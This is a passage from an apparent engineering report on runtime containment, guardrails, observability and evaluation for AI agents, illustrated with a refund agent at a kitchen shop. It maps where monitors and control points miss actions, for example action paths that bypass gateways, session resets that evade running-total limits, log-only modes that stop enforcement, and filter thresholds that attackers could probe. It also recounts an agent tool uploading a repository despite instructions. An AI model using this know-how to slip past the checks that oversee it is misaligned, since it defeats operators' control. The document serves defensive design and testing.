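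Only part of the damage can count against combined tools. The malware ran whenever Python started on an affected machine and searched the whole machine for cloud credentials, saved browser logins and other secrets. Any popular Python package could have delivered it, including one with a very narrow purpose. But the malware also queried the gateway's own database of provider keys, which was valuable because the gateway served a whole company. An attacker who controls such a gateway can also read the prompts and replies that pass through it.

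A team can limit the damage if an attacker takes over the gateway by giving its keys low spending caps and short lifetimes, and by storing traces on another system that the gateway can write to but not read. Giving the keys back to the agents isn't a way to avoid the risk, since the gateway exists partly to keep keys out of their reach.

Splitting the jobs among several suppliers adds a risk of its own, as the Trivy case suggests. Suppose every supplier has a 5% chance of shipping a malicious release in a given year. With one supplier, the shop has a 5% chance of an incident. With four independent suppliers, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If each of the four holds a quarter of the shop's secrets, the expected loss is the same in both cases, but four suppliers cause smaller, more frequent losses. The shop would lose all its secrets only if all four failed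 in the same year, and the chance of that is about one in 160,000.

This protection depends on keeping the four tools apart. If the shop installs all of them as Python packages on one server, malware in any of them can take everything on that server. The shop then has an 18.5% chance of a total loss each year and would be better off with one supplier.

### Rules that no monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives a mathematical reason to keep at least two of the jobs apart. It considers a monitor that watches a program step by step and can end the run before a forbidden step. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if three conditions hold. Whether a run breaks the rule must not depend on other runs. Any violation must occur at a definite point, after a finite number of steps. Nothing that happens later in the run can repair the violation.

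| Rule for the shop | Is there a definite point of violation? |
| --- | --- |
| No refund of $200 or more without approval | Yes, the moment the refund would run |
| No email to an outside address after the agent has read card data | Yes, the moment the email would leave |
| Every customer eventually gets a reply | No, because a reply could still come later |
| On average, 95% of replies are good | No, because good replies can make up for a bad one |

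A monitor can enforce more than limits on single actions. To enforce the email rule, for example, it only has to record whether the agent has read card data. Adding a deadline to the rule about replies would create a definite point of violation, but ending the run at that point would not produce the reply.

A gateway can't enforce average quality, because the average depends on many runs and a bad reply today doesn't settle what it will be next month. It could enforce a rule about a fixed number of replies. If at least 95% of the next 1,000 replies must be good, the 51st bad one breaks the rule, and the gateway could shut the agent down just before sending it. But the gateway would need to recognise bad replies with certainty, and 50 customers would already have received one. Teams therefore measure quality with an evaluation and don't try to enforce it.

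Schneider's monitor can only end a run. In 2005, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed that a monitor can enforce some additional rules if it can also remove or insert steps. The shop's guardrail does something similar when it masks a card number and lets the message through.

The theorem rules out the idea that a sufficiently good live monitor would make evaluation unnecessary. It doesn't address how companies should package their products, so a vendor can sell a monitor and an evaluator together without contradicting it.

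### When a filter marks its own work

Using one model for both filtering and evaluation has a less obvious drawback. Suppose the shop's agent writes 10,000 replies in a month, and 500 are bad. A filter with 80% recall removes 400 of them, so customers receive the other 100. At night the shop evaluates all the replies it sent.

If the evaluator uses the same model, prompt and threshold as the guardrail, it reports none of the 100 bad replies, because the same check has already passed them. An independent judge with the same recall would find about 80. The shop could then divide 80 by the known recall of 0.8 to get the true number, 100.

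| | Bad replies that customers received | Bad replies reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model as filter and judge | 100 | 0 |
| Independent judge with 80% recall | 100 | About 80 |

The reported count of zero would be wrong even though the filter and the judge both worked as designed. It would also stay at zero if the filter got worse. If the filter's recall fell to 50%, customers would get 250 bad replies, and the same model would again detect none.

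An exact zero requires the model to give the same verdict every time. A model with some randomness would reverse its verdict on a few borderline replies but still miss the ones it consistently misjudges. Giving the nightly judge information the filter lacked, such as the payment system's records, also helps.

Customers can easily create this arrangement by accident when a vendor uses one family of models for both jobs, as Splunk does with Luna-2. They can avoid it by choosing a different evaluator for the nightly sample or having people score part of the sample. Datadog's test set for AI Guard avoids the problem if people or another method decided which conversations were unsafe. If AI Guard had supplied those labels, it would have scored 100%.

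### Two layers that fail together

The same reasoning applies to two live checks. If each misses 10% of bad requests and their mistakes are independent, as people usually assume, the pair misses 10% of 10%, or 1%. But if both miss exactly the same requests, the pair still misses 10%.

Most real pairs fall in between. For two checks with the same miss rate *p* and a correlation *r* between their mistakes, the share that both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

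| Correlation between mistakes | Share missed by both | Out of 1,000 bad requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 100 |

A moderate correlation removes much of the benefit and makes the correction in the nightly judge example inaccurate. If the filter's and the second judge's mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, 60 of the 500 bad replies get past both. The judge then finds only 40 of the 100 that reached customers, and dividing by 0.8 gives an estimate of 50, half the true number.

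Before paying for a second layer, a team can measure how much the two checks' misses overlap by running each separately on the same set of known bad requests and counting the ones both miss. If each check misses 100 out of 1,000, about 10 shared misses would suggest independence, 40 would mean a correlation of about a third, and 100 would mean the checks are interchangeable. The test needs a fairly large set. With 100 bad requests and the same miss rates, independent checks would share one miss on average, but they would share three or more about 8% of the time.

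Buying the two checks from different companies doesn't guarantee independence, since both may rely on the same underlying model. AI Guard, for example, runs partly on OpenAI's commercial models, so a second filter based on an OpenAI model may have largely the same blind spots. Checks of different kinds are more likely to be independent. A cap on the refund amount still works when a polite tone fools a text filter, because the cap doesn't depend on the text.

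LiteLLM's release process shows how two safeguards can fail for the same reason. One engineer had to start a release and another had to approve it. LiteLLM had required the approval to come from an account tied to a particular device, but relaxed that requirement earlier in the week of the attack. The attacker used one engineer's stolen token to start the malicious release and a second engineer's token to approve it. Both tokens came from the same intrusion, so requiring two engineers gave little more protection than requiring one.

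### How veronica-core grew

veronica-core is itself a test of how long a narrow tool stays narrow. Its documentation in February 2026 defined containment mainly as limits on budget, steps and retries. By version 3.10, according to the project page for *VERONICA-core*, the library had more than 80 types of policy rule, covering such things as shell commands, network destinations, files and the identity of the agent. It can export its decisions for auditors and replay old execution logs to show what a new rule would have done. A separate program, called veronica, manages policies for a whole fleet of agents and provides a dashboard.

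Most of this growth follows from the library's original purpose. A team with 50 agents needs a way to distribute limits to all of them, and an auditor will want proof that the limits worked. The replay feature resembles evaluation, but it tests the rules rather than the quality of the agent's output. The library still has no content filter, and its page refers users who need one to other products. Its loop detector comes closest to checking content because it compares the wording of outputs, but it does so only to find repetition.

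So the developer has kept a modest version of the February claim, in which the enforcer excludes models that judge content or quality but includes records and management of its own decisions. The drawback is that reviewers must now check 80 types of rule instead of a few counters.

Putting the management program, veronica, in a separate repository keeps the dashboard's code out of the agent's process. The program and the library, veronica-core, still aren't fully independent, because veronica sets what veronica-core enforces. Someone who took over the management program could perhaps raise every agent's budget without touching the library. Signed policy files would prevent that only if the signing key were kept somewhere else.

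### Four meanings of "one tool"

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "one tool" to mean four different things. For example, two products from one vendor can run on different machines, and libraries from two vendors can run in the same process.

| What is single | What it means | Arguments that bear on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor | One company supplies all the parts | Less integration work, and dependence on one company's releases |
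| Interface | Staff use one screen and one set of records | Faster investigations, and patterns that span several steps |
| Process | The parts run in one program, with the same memory and access | Conflicting needs, faults that spread, and more code to verify |
| Point of failure | One fault or intrusion disables or exposes several protections | Stolen gateways, shared judges and correlated mistakes |

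Combining the tools makes most sense at the interface. Nobody in this debate argues that an investigator should have to search four sets of records, and even veronica-core exports its data to other companies' tools. The argument for separation is strongest for processes and points of failure, where actual incidents support it. The choice of vendor matters less than vendors suggest in their marketing, because it doesn't determine whether the tools share an interface, a process or a point of failure. Palo Alto Networks, for instance, provides its gateway, identity checks and observability through three separately named products.

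Ariel Assaraf, the chief executive of Coralogix, holds both positions. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, he says that a separate enforcement point has to stand between the agent and its tools, and that the agent should never get unrestricted credentials. He also wants records of tool calls and policy decisions kept with those of outages, security events and human corrections, because an agent can complete every request without an error and still do harm. Coralogix sells a combined platform, so combining the records suits its business, but the two positions are compatible. The shop's gateway could refuse a $2,000 refund without relying on a dashboard, then send a copy of the decision to the system where staff read the other records.

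## How deployed systems divide the four jobs

The big platforms already sell something close to the separate enforcement point and shared records that Assaraf recommends. Amazon, Microsoft and Red Hat each cover all four jobs under one brand, but not in a single program. On all three platforms, a separate component can refuse a tool call, and evaluation runs elsewhere. The platforms differ in where that component runs and how many of the other jobs depend on it.

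### A map of five systems

The last row of the table isn't a product. It is one selection that a team could make from open-source tools.

| System | Runtime containment | Content guardrails | Observability | Output evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Gateway with a policy engine, and a microVM for each session | Bedrock Guardrails, which a policy can call | Traces and policy decisions in CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service | Scores for a sample of the sessions in CloudWatch |
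| Microsoft Foundry with the Agent Governance Toolkit | The toolkit's policy engine, and sandboxed sessions for agents that Foundry hosts | Foundry guardrails | Foundry's traces, and the toolkit's log of decisions | Foundry evaluations, before release and on live traffic |
| Red Hat OpenShift AI 3.5 | OpenShell sandbox with its own policy engine (developer preview) | NeMo Guardrails | MLflow traces, and separate security events from OpenShell | Garak, which tests resistance to attacks |
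| Claude Code | Permission modes and a process sandbox | Auto mode, a classifier of proposed actions | Security events, if it runs inside OpenShell | A separate framework, such as Inspect |
| Open-source selection | veronica-core for budgets, agentgateway for tool calls, OpenShell for isolation | A separate filter that agentgateway calls | OpenTelemetry and MLflow | Inspect |

Red Hat's entry for evaluation, Garak, covers less than Amazon's or Microsoft's. Garak tries known attacks on an agent to find out which ones work. It could reveal that a customer can talk the shop's agent into a refund, but not that the agent's ordinary refunds break the returns policy.

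In the open-source row, agentgateway is a gateway that can call a content filter running elsewhere. Its documentation uses Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails as the example, so a team can use Amazon's filter without the rest of Amazon's platform. By default, agentgateway's request filter reads messages and tool results, but a team has to change a setting to include the arguments of tool calls.

These products change so fast that a comparison from last spring is already out of date. In June, AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) that its permission rules could use content filters. In August, InfoQ (2026) reported on Dogwood, a new AWS language for such rules. In November, Microsoft presented a standalone Azure AI Gateway, according to InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026).

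### The refund on Amazon's platform

Suppose the shop's agent runs on AgentCore and proposes the $180 refund. The agent's code runs in a microVM that AWS dedicates to one session, and the refund tool sits behind the gateway. The gateway intercepts the call and passes it to the policy engine. The engine first computes a decision, and the gateway then allows or refuses the call, as AWS explains in *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*.

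The shop can write its rule in Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a sample rule meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", and only by a user called John. But the rule tests whether the amount is below 500, so the gateway would refuse John a refund of exactly $500. The engine enforces the rule as written, so a person has to catch the mistake.

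A rule can also depend on a content filter. Jinno (2026) tested this in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*. The policy service sends the text to Bedrock Guardrails, gets back a score, and compares it with the threshold in the rule. The gateway consistently refused a threat in English but let a Japanese one through once in four attempts, probably because the score varied around the threshold. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promises "deterministic enforcement". That holds for the refund cap, but a rule that uses the filter can give different results for the same text if the score varies.

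With Dogwood, a separate language that accepts every valid Cedar policy, a rule can also depend on earlier events in the session. For example, the shop could refuse any refund that brings the session's total above $300. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes limits on such rules. The history covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so a caller can get a new $300 limit by starting a new session. A rule that adds up completed refunds also misses any still in progress. If the agent requested two $180 refunds at once, both could pass, just as the parallel model calls described earlier overran a budget. AWS advises waiting for one action's response before requesting another that depends on it.

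AWS also ends open sessions when a rule of this kind changes, because their history no longer matches the rules. A shop that raised its limit at noon would cut off customers in the middle of a conversation.

Once the gateway allows the refund, the tool runs. If the shop has turned on tracing, a record of the gateway's decision goes to CloudWatch with the other spans. Evaluation reads the traces from CloudWatch and has no part in the call. AWS's *Create online evaluation* gives the default sample as 10% of sessions, so the refund on day 41 would have a 90% chance of not being scored. A developer can raise the share, but in AWS's Python sample code a sampling rate of 1.0 means 1% of sessions, not all of them. AWS says the scores go back into CloudWatch.

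Amazon's permission checks, running totals and content filters therefore share a policy language and an enforcement point, while traces and evaluation share a data store. With a shared enforcement point, a fault in the filter can stop legitimate work. When Jinno wrote one filter rule for two models, the gateway refused every request to one of them, including harmless ones, and returned an error that it couldn't evaluate the rule. A rule that checked replies blocked every streamed reply for a similar reason. The gateway was failing closed, which is appropriate when a request involves a refund but is an inconvenience when the message is only a greeting.

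AWS also lets a team test rules in the shared engine by recording decisions without enforcing them, either for a single rule or for the whole engine. If someone at the shop switched the whole engine to this mode to tune a content filter, the refund cap would stop being enforced too. An $18,000 refund would go through even though the engine had logged a decision to refuse it.

### The refund on Microsoft's platform

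Microsoft divides the work between two products. Foundry hosts agents, filters text, stores traces and runs evaluations. The Agent Governance Toolkit is free, open-source software for permission checks. Microsoft (2026) released it in April as seven packages that a team can install separately, and its core doesn't need Microsoft's cloud.

Microsoft is building the toolkit's policies around the open specification described at the start of this report, which has eight checkpoints. When the shop's agent proposes the refund, the harness reaches the checkpoint just before a tool call. It passes a software library a snapshot of the tool's name, the amount, the caller's role and anything else the rule may need. The library runs any classifiers or LLM judges the team has configured and adds their results to the snapshot. A policy engine then applies a rule, which can be written in Rego, a widely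 used policy language. The engine returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate. The harness carries out the verdict.

As on Amazon's platform, the filter supplies a fact and a separate rule determines the response. But the library runs inside the harness's process, so it is open to tampering in the same way as veronica-core. It also keeps no history of its own. Microsoft requires the harness to put earlier tool calls into the snapshot, so if the harness leaves out a previous refund, the rule can't count it.

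| | Amazon | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What computes the decision | A policy engine attached to the gateway | A policy engine that the library calls |
| What carries it out | The gateway, outside the agent's code | The harness |
| Policy language | Cedar or Dogwood, for permissions, running totals and filter scores | Rego or another policy language, with filter scores as input |
| Who supplies the session's history | The policy engine | The harness |
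| Where the records go | CloudWatch, for traces, decisions and scores | The toolkit's log for decisions, Foundry for traces |
| If the team has loaded no rules | Refuse | Allow, at least before version 4.0 |

The last row comes from *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, Microsoft's page about the toolkit. If a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load the policy files, the agent can do anything, and the dashboard still shows it as "governed". But if an error occurs during a check, the toolkit refuses the action. The page also warns that the toolkit's log records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, not whether the action succeeded. If the payment company rejected the refund, the log would still contain "allowed", and an investigator would need Foundry's trace to find out that no money had moved.

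Microsoft describes the toolkit as one layer among several. It doesn't moderate content or isolate the agent, so Microsoft recommends adding a content filter, along with container and network restrictions. Microsoft sells a platform, but within its own product range it makes much the same argument for a narrow enforcer as veronica-core's developer did.

Foundry's own guardrails have separate settings, with gaps that a buyer could easily miss. In June 2026, they covered only agents built in Foundry's agent service, not other agents that a team had registered there. An agent's guardrail also replaces the one on its model. If the shop's model has a guardrail that checks replies for personal data, and someone gives the agent a new guardrail that checks only for violence, the agent's replies no longer get the check for personal data.

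### Separate tools under one brand

Red Hat's platform is largely a collection of open-source projects that other organisations also use, including NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and OpenShell. Its components share less than Amazon's do. OpenShell has its own policies for files, networks and processes, while NeMo Guardrails uses a different language to define what the agent may say and when a tool call needs checking.

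Red Hat also deliberately keeps the records in two places. OpenShell produces security events in a format that security teams' existing software can read, while traces go to the engineers who run the platform. This suits a company where different people do those two jobs, but someone investigating a refused connection may have to match a security event with the trace of the run that caused it.

Red Hat's guide describes running Claude Code inside OpenShell, which adds limits independent of the coding agent's own permission system. In the guide's sample log, the sandbox blocks Claude Code from connecting to GitHub but gives `curl`, a common program for web requests, read-only access. If Claude Code can run `curl`, the read-only limit protects the repository far more than the limit on which programs can connect.

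OpenShell can send an agent's proposed network rules to a developer, and it also has an automatic mode for low-risk ones. Before this mode accepts a rule, a formal prover checks four conditions, such as whether the rule would let a program use credentials at a destination it couldn't reach before. If the prover finds a problem, a person must decide. The agent's explanation for wanting the access doesn't affect the result, which is sensible because a manipulated agent could write a convincing one.

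Teams without a platform can copy most of this, but rules based on session history are harder to copy. Dogwood is open source, but according to InfoQ, AWS offers the published interpreter for exploring and testing the language, not for production. A team would have to build its own reliable record of events, with trustworthy timestamps and each customer's history kept separate.

### What a control can check from where it sits

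Buying a separate enforcement component doesn't guarantee that the agent's actions reach it. In *guardscope*, published in November, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 action paths, or routes by which a model's decision can take effect. Calling a tool on another server is one path, and calling a tool on the same machine is another. They then worked out which paths a control could check from each of eight placements, ranging from no control to one in the operating system's kernel.

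An action counts as checked if it crosses an enforcement point, and as prevented if some other barrier, such as a closed network, blocks it. Otherwise it counts as bypassed.

| Placement of the control | Paths checked, by design | What the control can read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway | 1 | The content of each request to a tool |
| Gateway with a closed network | 1, with another prevented | The same |
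| Gateway with a closed network, and local tools routed through it | 3, with another prevented | The same |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| The harness's permission system plus a gateway | 5 | All of that, plus the content of requests |
| A policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | The values of the arguments |
| The kernel | 13 | Files, addresses and processes, but not the tool or session |

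The counts leave out paths whose outcome depends on how a team sets up its system, such as whether a second agent inherits the first one's rules.

The kernel covers by far the most paths, but its records are of little use for judging a refund. They would show a process opening a connection to the payment company, whether the refund was $180 or $18,000. They also include activity from every other program on the machine, much of it unrelated to the agent. A gateway receives the tool's name and the amount, which the refund rule needs, but only for calls that come through it.

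To test this analysis, Toyoda and colleagues replayed a fixed list of 15 actions without a model, so that each run was the same. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. The researchers compared this record with each control's own log, so a control got no credit for a refusal that hadn't worked. They started each run only after sending an action that the policy had to refuse and seeing the refusal in the log. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up could have appeared to miss actions.

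The results matched the analysis for the actions the researchers tested, with an important exception in the kernel. When they combined a harness's permission system with Microsoft's toolkit as a gateway, the pair checked all seven tool calls on the list, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked.

ActPlane, a research tool that enforces policies in the kernel, could in principle have checked all 15 actions from its position. It checked seven but missed all seven tool calls and one network action, which falls in a documented gap in its coverage. It also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that the researchers tried, so a team may have trouble deploying it.

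The harness (with its gateway) and ActPlane missed mostly different actions. Between them, they checked 14 of the 15, although the researchers didn't test them together.

### How far to trust the counts

The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths. The counts for the other 11 paths and the figure of 13 for the kernel come from reasoning about how the systems work. ActPlane's result shows that a real tool can fall far short of such a figure. The list of paths may also be incomplete, since the researchers drew it up in discussion with two AI models and can't rule out other paths.

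"Checked" also doesn't mean that the control's decision was correct. The paths aren't equally important, so a control that covers 13 of 15 doesn't remove 87% of the risk.

How much a narrow placement matters depends on what the agent can do. If the shop's support agent has only a few tools, all on other servers and behind the gateway, the path that a plain gateway checks may be the only one the agent can use. A coding agent that can write and run its own programs has many more paths, so a gateway in front of its tools covers only a small part of what it can do.

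Toyoda and colleagues also sorted several dozen existing systems by placement, based mostly on documentation and source code. Most had placements with narrower coverage. Gateways were the largest group and included LiteLLM and Microsoft Foundry's routed tool calls. Claude Code and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, were among the systems relying on the harness's own permission system. ActPlane was the only kernel-level policy tool.

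The study makes the market look somewhat weaker than it is by counting checks separately from barriers. Its figure of five for a harness's permission system is for one without a sandbox, but Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both offer a sandbox. A sandbox with a closed network can block an action without analyzing what it does.

The table's most useful row for the dispute over one tool or several adds a gateway to the harness's permission system. The combination checks the same five paths as the permission system alone, though the gateway can improve decisions by providing more detail about some calls. Five of the 15 paths bypass every placement above the kernel, so adding a second control above the kernel gives no extra protection on those paths, whether it comes from the same vendor or a different one.

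Controls that all sit at the gateway have this problem, whether they belong to one platform or to several narrow tools. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers, such as a harness's permission system and monitoring in the kernel. Running Claude Code inside OpenShell comes close to this, since Claude Code's checks can use the details of each tool call and the kernel enforces the sandbox's limits on whatever runs afterwards. The study didn't measure that pairing, so a team that adopts it would have to test which actions still get through.

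## Connecting the parts and testing that they hold

A team that runs Claude Code inside OpenShell has two products that can refuse an action, each with its own messages and records. The kitchen shop could easily have a filter, a budget limiter, a gateway, tracing software and a nightly judge from five different suppliers. The shop has to connect them before it can test whether they work together.

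### One identifier for each run

The shop's web server should create a random identifier when a customer's message arrives, and every component should copy it into its own records. Without the identifier, an engineer has to match records by time, which fails when two customers ask for refunds in the same second.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, reserves a field called `traceparent` for carrying the identifier in tool calls. According to MCP's *Server Context*, which documents the standard's Ruby toolkit, the field reaches the tool unchanged. But the toolkit doesn't depend on OpenTelemetry, so a developer still has to write the code that passes the value to the tracing software.

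Each component should take the identifier from the request rather than from its own settings. This is how guardscope works, and it lets Toyoda and colleagues detect a fabricated identifier. The nightly judge copies the identifier from the stored trace and saves it with its score. OpenTelemetry has standard fields for a numerical score and a label such as "pass" or "fail".

If the shop keeps only 10% of its traces, nine out of ten refusals will have an identifier that leads to no trace. It should therefore keep the trace of every run that contains a refusal.

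### One format for refusals

A refusal should give the agent enough information to decide what to do next. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes a new open-source sandbox from AWS, where an example rule lets an agent post to Slack three times in ten minutes. The fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait instead of looking for another way to post.

Different products use different words for a refusal, such as "halt", "deny" or "block". The shop can write a small converter for each product that puts its refusals into a common format and keeps a reference to the original log entry, as guardscope does. *Why AI Governance*, part of a workshop on Docker's tools for controlling agents, lists four things in each decision record: the user's identity, the time, the session and the rule that applied. The shop also needs each record to include the action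 and some advice for the agent.

Suppose the shop now has a rule against late refunds, and a customer asks to return a $120 kettle that arrived 44 days ago. The gateway's refusal could look like this, with the identifier shortened:

```
run:        4f1c
time:       14:03:22
user:       customer 2209, role refund-agent
action:     process_refund, order 5107, $120
decision:   refuse
rule:       refund-window, version 2
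retry:      no
next step:  explain the 30-day limit, offer to ask staff
```

The agent receives only the last four lines. Naming the rule does no harm here because the returns policy is public. A content filter should record its score and threshold only in the log, because an attacker could use them to reword a message until it passes.

The same refusal then appears in all four records.

| Record | Entry for run 4f1c | What it adds |
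| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter | Customer's message and agent's reply both passed, nothing masked | The text itself was harmless |
| Gateway | `process_refund` refused by `refund-window`, version 2, delivered 44 days ago | The reason for the refusal |
| Trace | The tool call ends with an error after 0.03 seconds, and another model call writes the reply | How the agent responded |
| Score | "Pass": no refund in the payment system, and the reply explained the policy | Whether the result was right |

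The score shows that the shop got the result it wanted, though an engineer who saw only the trace might count this run as a failure because it contains an error. If the agent had told the customer that the money was on its way, the filter and the gateway would probably have recorded the same decisions, but the score would have been "fail".

### The order of checks

The shop should generally run quick checks first, so that it doesn't pay for a model to judge a call that a simple rule would block. The time allowances below are illustrative and leave room for the delays reported earlier.

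| Order | Check before a tool call | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Steps, budget and deadline | 5 ms |
| 2 | Pattern filter that can mask text in the arguments | 5 ms |
| 3 | Permission check, including a lookup in the order database | 100 ms |
| 4 | Classifier or LLM judge, for free text only | 2 s |
| 5 | Approval by staff, if a rule requires it | 1 day |
| 6 | Steps 1 and 3 again, if staff took part | 105 ms |

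An ordinary refund contains no free text, so it skips the classifier and its checks take at most 110 milliseconds. The checks on an email can take just over two seconds.

The filter that edits text has to run before the permission check. Otherwise, the gateway could approve one set of arguments and run another. The classifier runs later, but it can't cause this problem because it can only allow or refuse a request. The last step is necessary because the facts can change while a request waits for approval. If a colleague refunds the same order by phone, the gateway has to detect that before it pays a second time.

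Every rule also needs a named owner who can change it when it blocks a good customer. The shop can keep a list of each rule's owner, purpose, review date and test, but the list will go out of date unless somebody compares it with the rules the gateway has loaded. Docker's *A new security baseline for enterprise agentic adoption* recommends a similar registry for agents, with each agent's owner, purpose, tools and credentials, based on what is running now rather than on a configuration from six months ago.

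### What to do when a part breaks down

A check that exceeds its time limit has failed, just like one that crashes. The team should decide in advance what happens when a check fails.

| What breaks down | What should happen | Closed or open? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox | The run doesn't start | Closed |
| Budget limiter | The harness makes no more model calls and saves the run's state | Closed |
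| Permission check, or a database it needs | The gateway refuses the call or sends it to staff | Closed |
| Approval by staff | The run stays paused, and the request expires after a day | Closed |
| Filter on customers' questions | The agent keeps answering but loses its refund and email tools | Partly open |
| Filter on outgoing emails | Emails wait until the filter works again | Closed |
| Tracing server | The agent keeps working, spans collect on a local disk, and an alert goes out | Open |
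| Nightly judge | Runs stay unscored, and the shop releases no new version | Open for customers, closed for releases |
| Alerting | A separate service raises an alarm when regular test signals stop arriving | Open, for a short time |

Whether a filter should fail open or closed depends on the stakes. If one message in 1,000 is bad, a filter that fails closed blocks 999 good messages for every bad one it stops. This is worthwhile only if the bad message would do more than 999 times as much harm as blocking a good one. An insult almost certainly wouldn't, but an email containing another customer's card details might. Attackers who know that a filter fails open can also try to overload it, which is a good reason to take away the agent's riskier tools while the filter is down.

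Failing closed also has a drawback, because refunds stop whenever any check is down. If refunds depend on five checks that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all five work about 99.5% of the time. The shop then can't issue refunds for about 3.6 hours a month, compared with 43 minutes with only one check.

### When a missing record should stop an action

When an export to OpenTelemetry fails, veronica-core still enforces its limits and the agent can keep running. This suits a library meant to prevent runaway spending, because limits matter most when nobody can see what the agents are doing.

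If a law or contract requires a record of every refund, the gateway instead has to write a log entry before it issues the refund, and refuse the refund if the write fails. A local disk is better for this than a remote server because fewer things can interrupt the write. After the refund, the gateway writes a second entry with the result. If it crashes between the two, staff can use the unmatched first entry to identify the refund they need to look up with the payment company.

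veronica-core's own audit log wouldn't satisfy such a duty, because it leaves out the refunds that went through normally. According to *VERONICA-core*, it is also append-only just within a session, so the shop would have to store the entries somewhere more permanent. The stricter arrangement should apply only to the actions that the duty covers. An order lookup can go ahead without a record.

### Settings that silently fail to apply

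Unlike a component that breaks down, which usually produces an error, a policy that never loaded may produce none, and the agent works without it. On September 25, 2026, GitHub released a validator for the settings files that companies use to control its coding assistant, Copilot. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, by Convective, a consultancy that sets up AI systems, quotes GitHub's explanation that badly formed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced".

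A valid file can still fail to reach a machine. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* warns that if a company distributes the file itself, the policy doesn't restrict any machine that hasn't received it. Updates from GitHub's server can take about an hour to apply. Someone with licences from two organisations may not get the settings if they have selected the wrong organisation for billing.

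Settings from different places can also conflict. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference*, settings from a company's device management system take precedence over those from GitHub's server. If an administrator tightens a setting on the server but leaves a looser value in the device management system, the looser one applies.

Sandboxes can fail just as quietly. GitLab normally runs coding agents on its platform in a sandbox, but a job without the necessary privileges runs unprotected, with only a warning in its log. GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes the job fail instead. That setting can't guarantee isolation for projects that use their own container image, because GitLab checks for the sandbox program and the image can supply its own version of that program. Convective reports that the local sandbox in GitHub's Copilot app stops with an error if it can't apply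 its rules, though this sandbox doesn't cover cloud sessions.

A rule can load correctly and still have no effect. In Strands Box, a team can write a rule that blocks web requests after the agent has read customer data. The rule relies on a shared history in which the sandbox's checkpoints record each read. But if the team also gives the agent direct access to the customer folder, the operating system handles those reads, so they are missing from the history and the rule never applies. Strands Box itself is working correctly, and a validator that checks only the policy file would find nothing wrong.

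### Acceptance tests

The only way to rule out such failures is to try the forbidden actions. The shop could use the following tests.

| Test | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| Before the agent starts work, a script requests a refund on another customer's order, then a valid one on a test order | The gateway refuses the first and logs the rule. Only the second appears in the payment system |
| A script in the sandbox opens a permitted, a forbidden and an unlisted web address | Only the permitted address loads |
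| Staff plant a fake key in a forbidden folder and give the agent an ordinary task | The key never appears in outgoing traffic |
| With a budget of $0.10, the agent starts three parallel model calls at $0.04 each | Two calls run, the limiter refuses the third, and the provider bills $0.08 |
| Staff disconnect the tracing server and repeat the refund and budget tests | The same calls fail, and an alert reports that traces have stopped arriving |
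| Staff send the filter 100 known bad texts and 100 harmless ones | The numbers of flags match the filter's measured error rates |
| Staff add 40 wrong runs to the nightly sample | The judge finds about as many as its measured recall predicts |
| Staff trigger an alert at 3 a.m. without warning | A person responds and the agent stops within 20 minutes |

The web test comes from *Network Enforcement Demo*, another part of the Docker workshop. The permitted address matters as much as the other two because a sandbox with a broken network connection would also block everything forbidden. The valid refund is needed for the same reason, since a gateway that refuses every call would pass a test made up only of forbidden calls.

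A script that attempts forbidden actions tests the gateway more reliably than asking the agent to attempt them. Convective recommends asking the agent, but the model may decline on its own, leaving the gateway untested. The script has to run in the same sandbox and with the same credentials as the agent, or it tests a different system. After each refusal, the shop should also check the payment system to confirm that the action was blocked, because the gateway's log records only the refusal.

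The fake key can expose leaks that don't result from the model's choices. In *AI Agent Governance*, Roy and Narang describe how a researcher called Cereblab intercepted traffic from the coding agent Grok Build in July 2026. The agent's software was uploading the whole repository in the background, including fake secrets Cereblab had planted. A follow-up found that the upload also contained files Cereblab had told the agent not to read. The instruction applied to the model, but the program around it made the upload. Whole-repository uploads stopped on July 13.

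The filter and the judge will make some mistakes even when they work properly, so their tests should allow for some misses. A filter with 95% recall should catch about 95 of the 100 bad texts, and it would catch 90 or fewer by chance only about 3% of the time. A judge with 90% recall should find about 36 of the 40 wrong runs. The lenient judge described earlier, which approved 43% of bad cases, would find only about 23. The planted runs need a label hidden from the judge so the shop can leave them out of its quality figures.

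The alert drill should measure the time from the agent's action until the agent has stopped. Timing from the action matters because the records can be late. GitLab's *AI Governance* describes a dashboard that collects sessions from the coding agents Cursor and Codex every 30 minutes, so an alert based on it could begin half an hour late. GitLab also provides a command that confirms the recording is set up. The drill should not end when someone answers the alert, because the attempt to stop the agent can still fail, as it did in OpenAI's September incident.

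The refund and web tests take seconds and can run every time the harness starts. The others should run after each relevant change, including updates by suppliers, because these can stop a rule from applying. After changing Copilot's settings, an administrator has to restart the program or wait an hour before testing, or the test may check the old policy.

### From a trace to a rule

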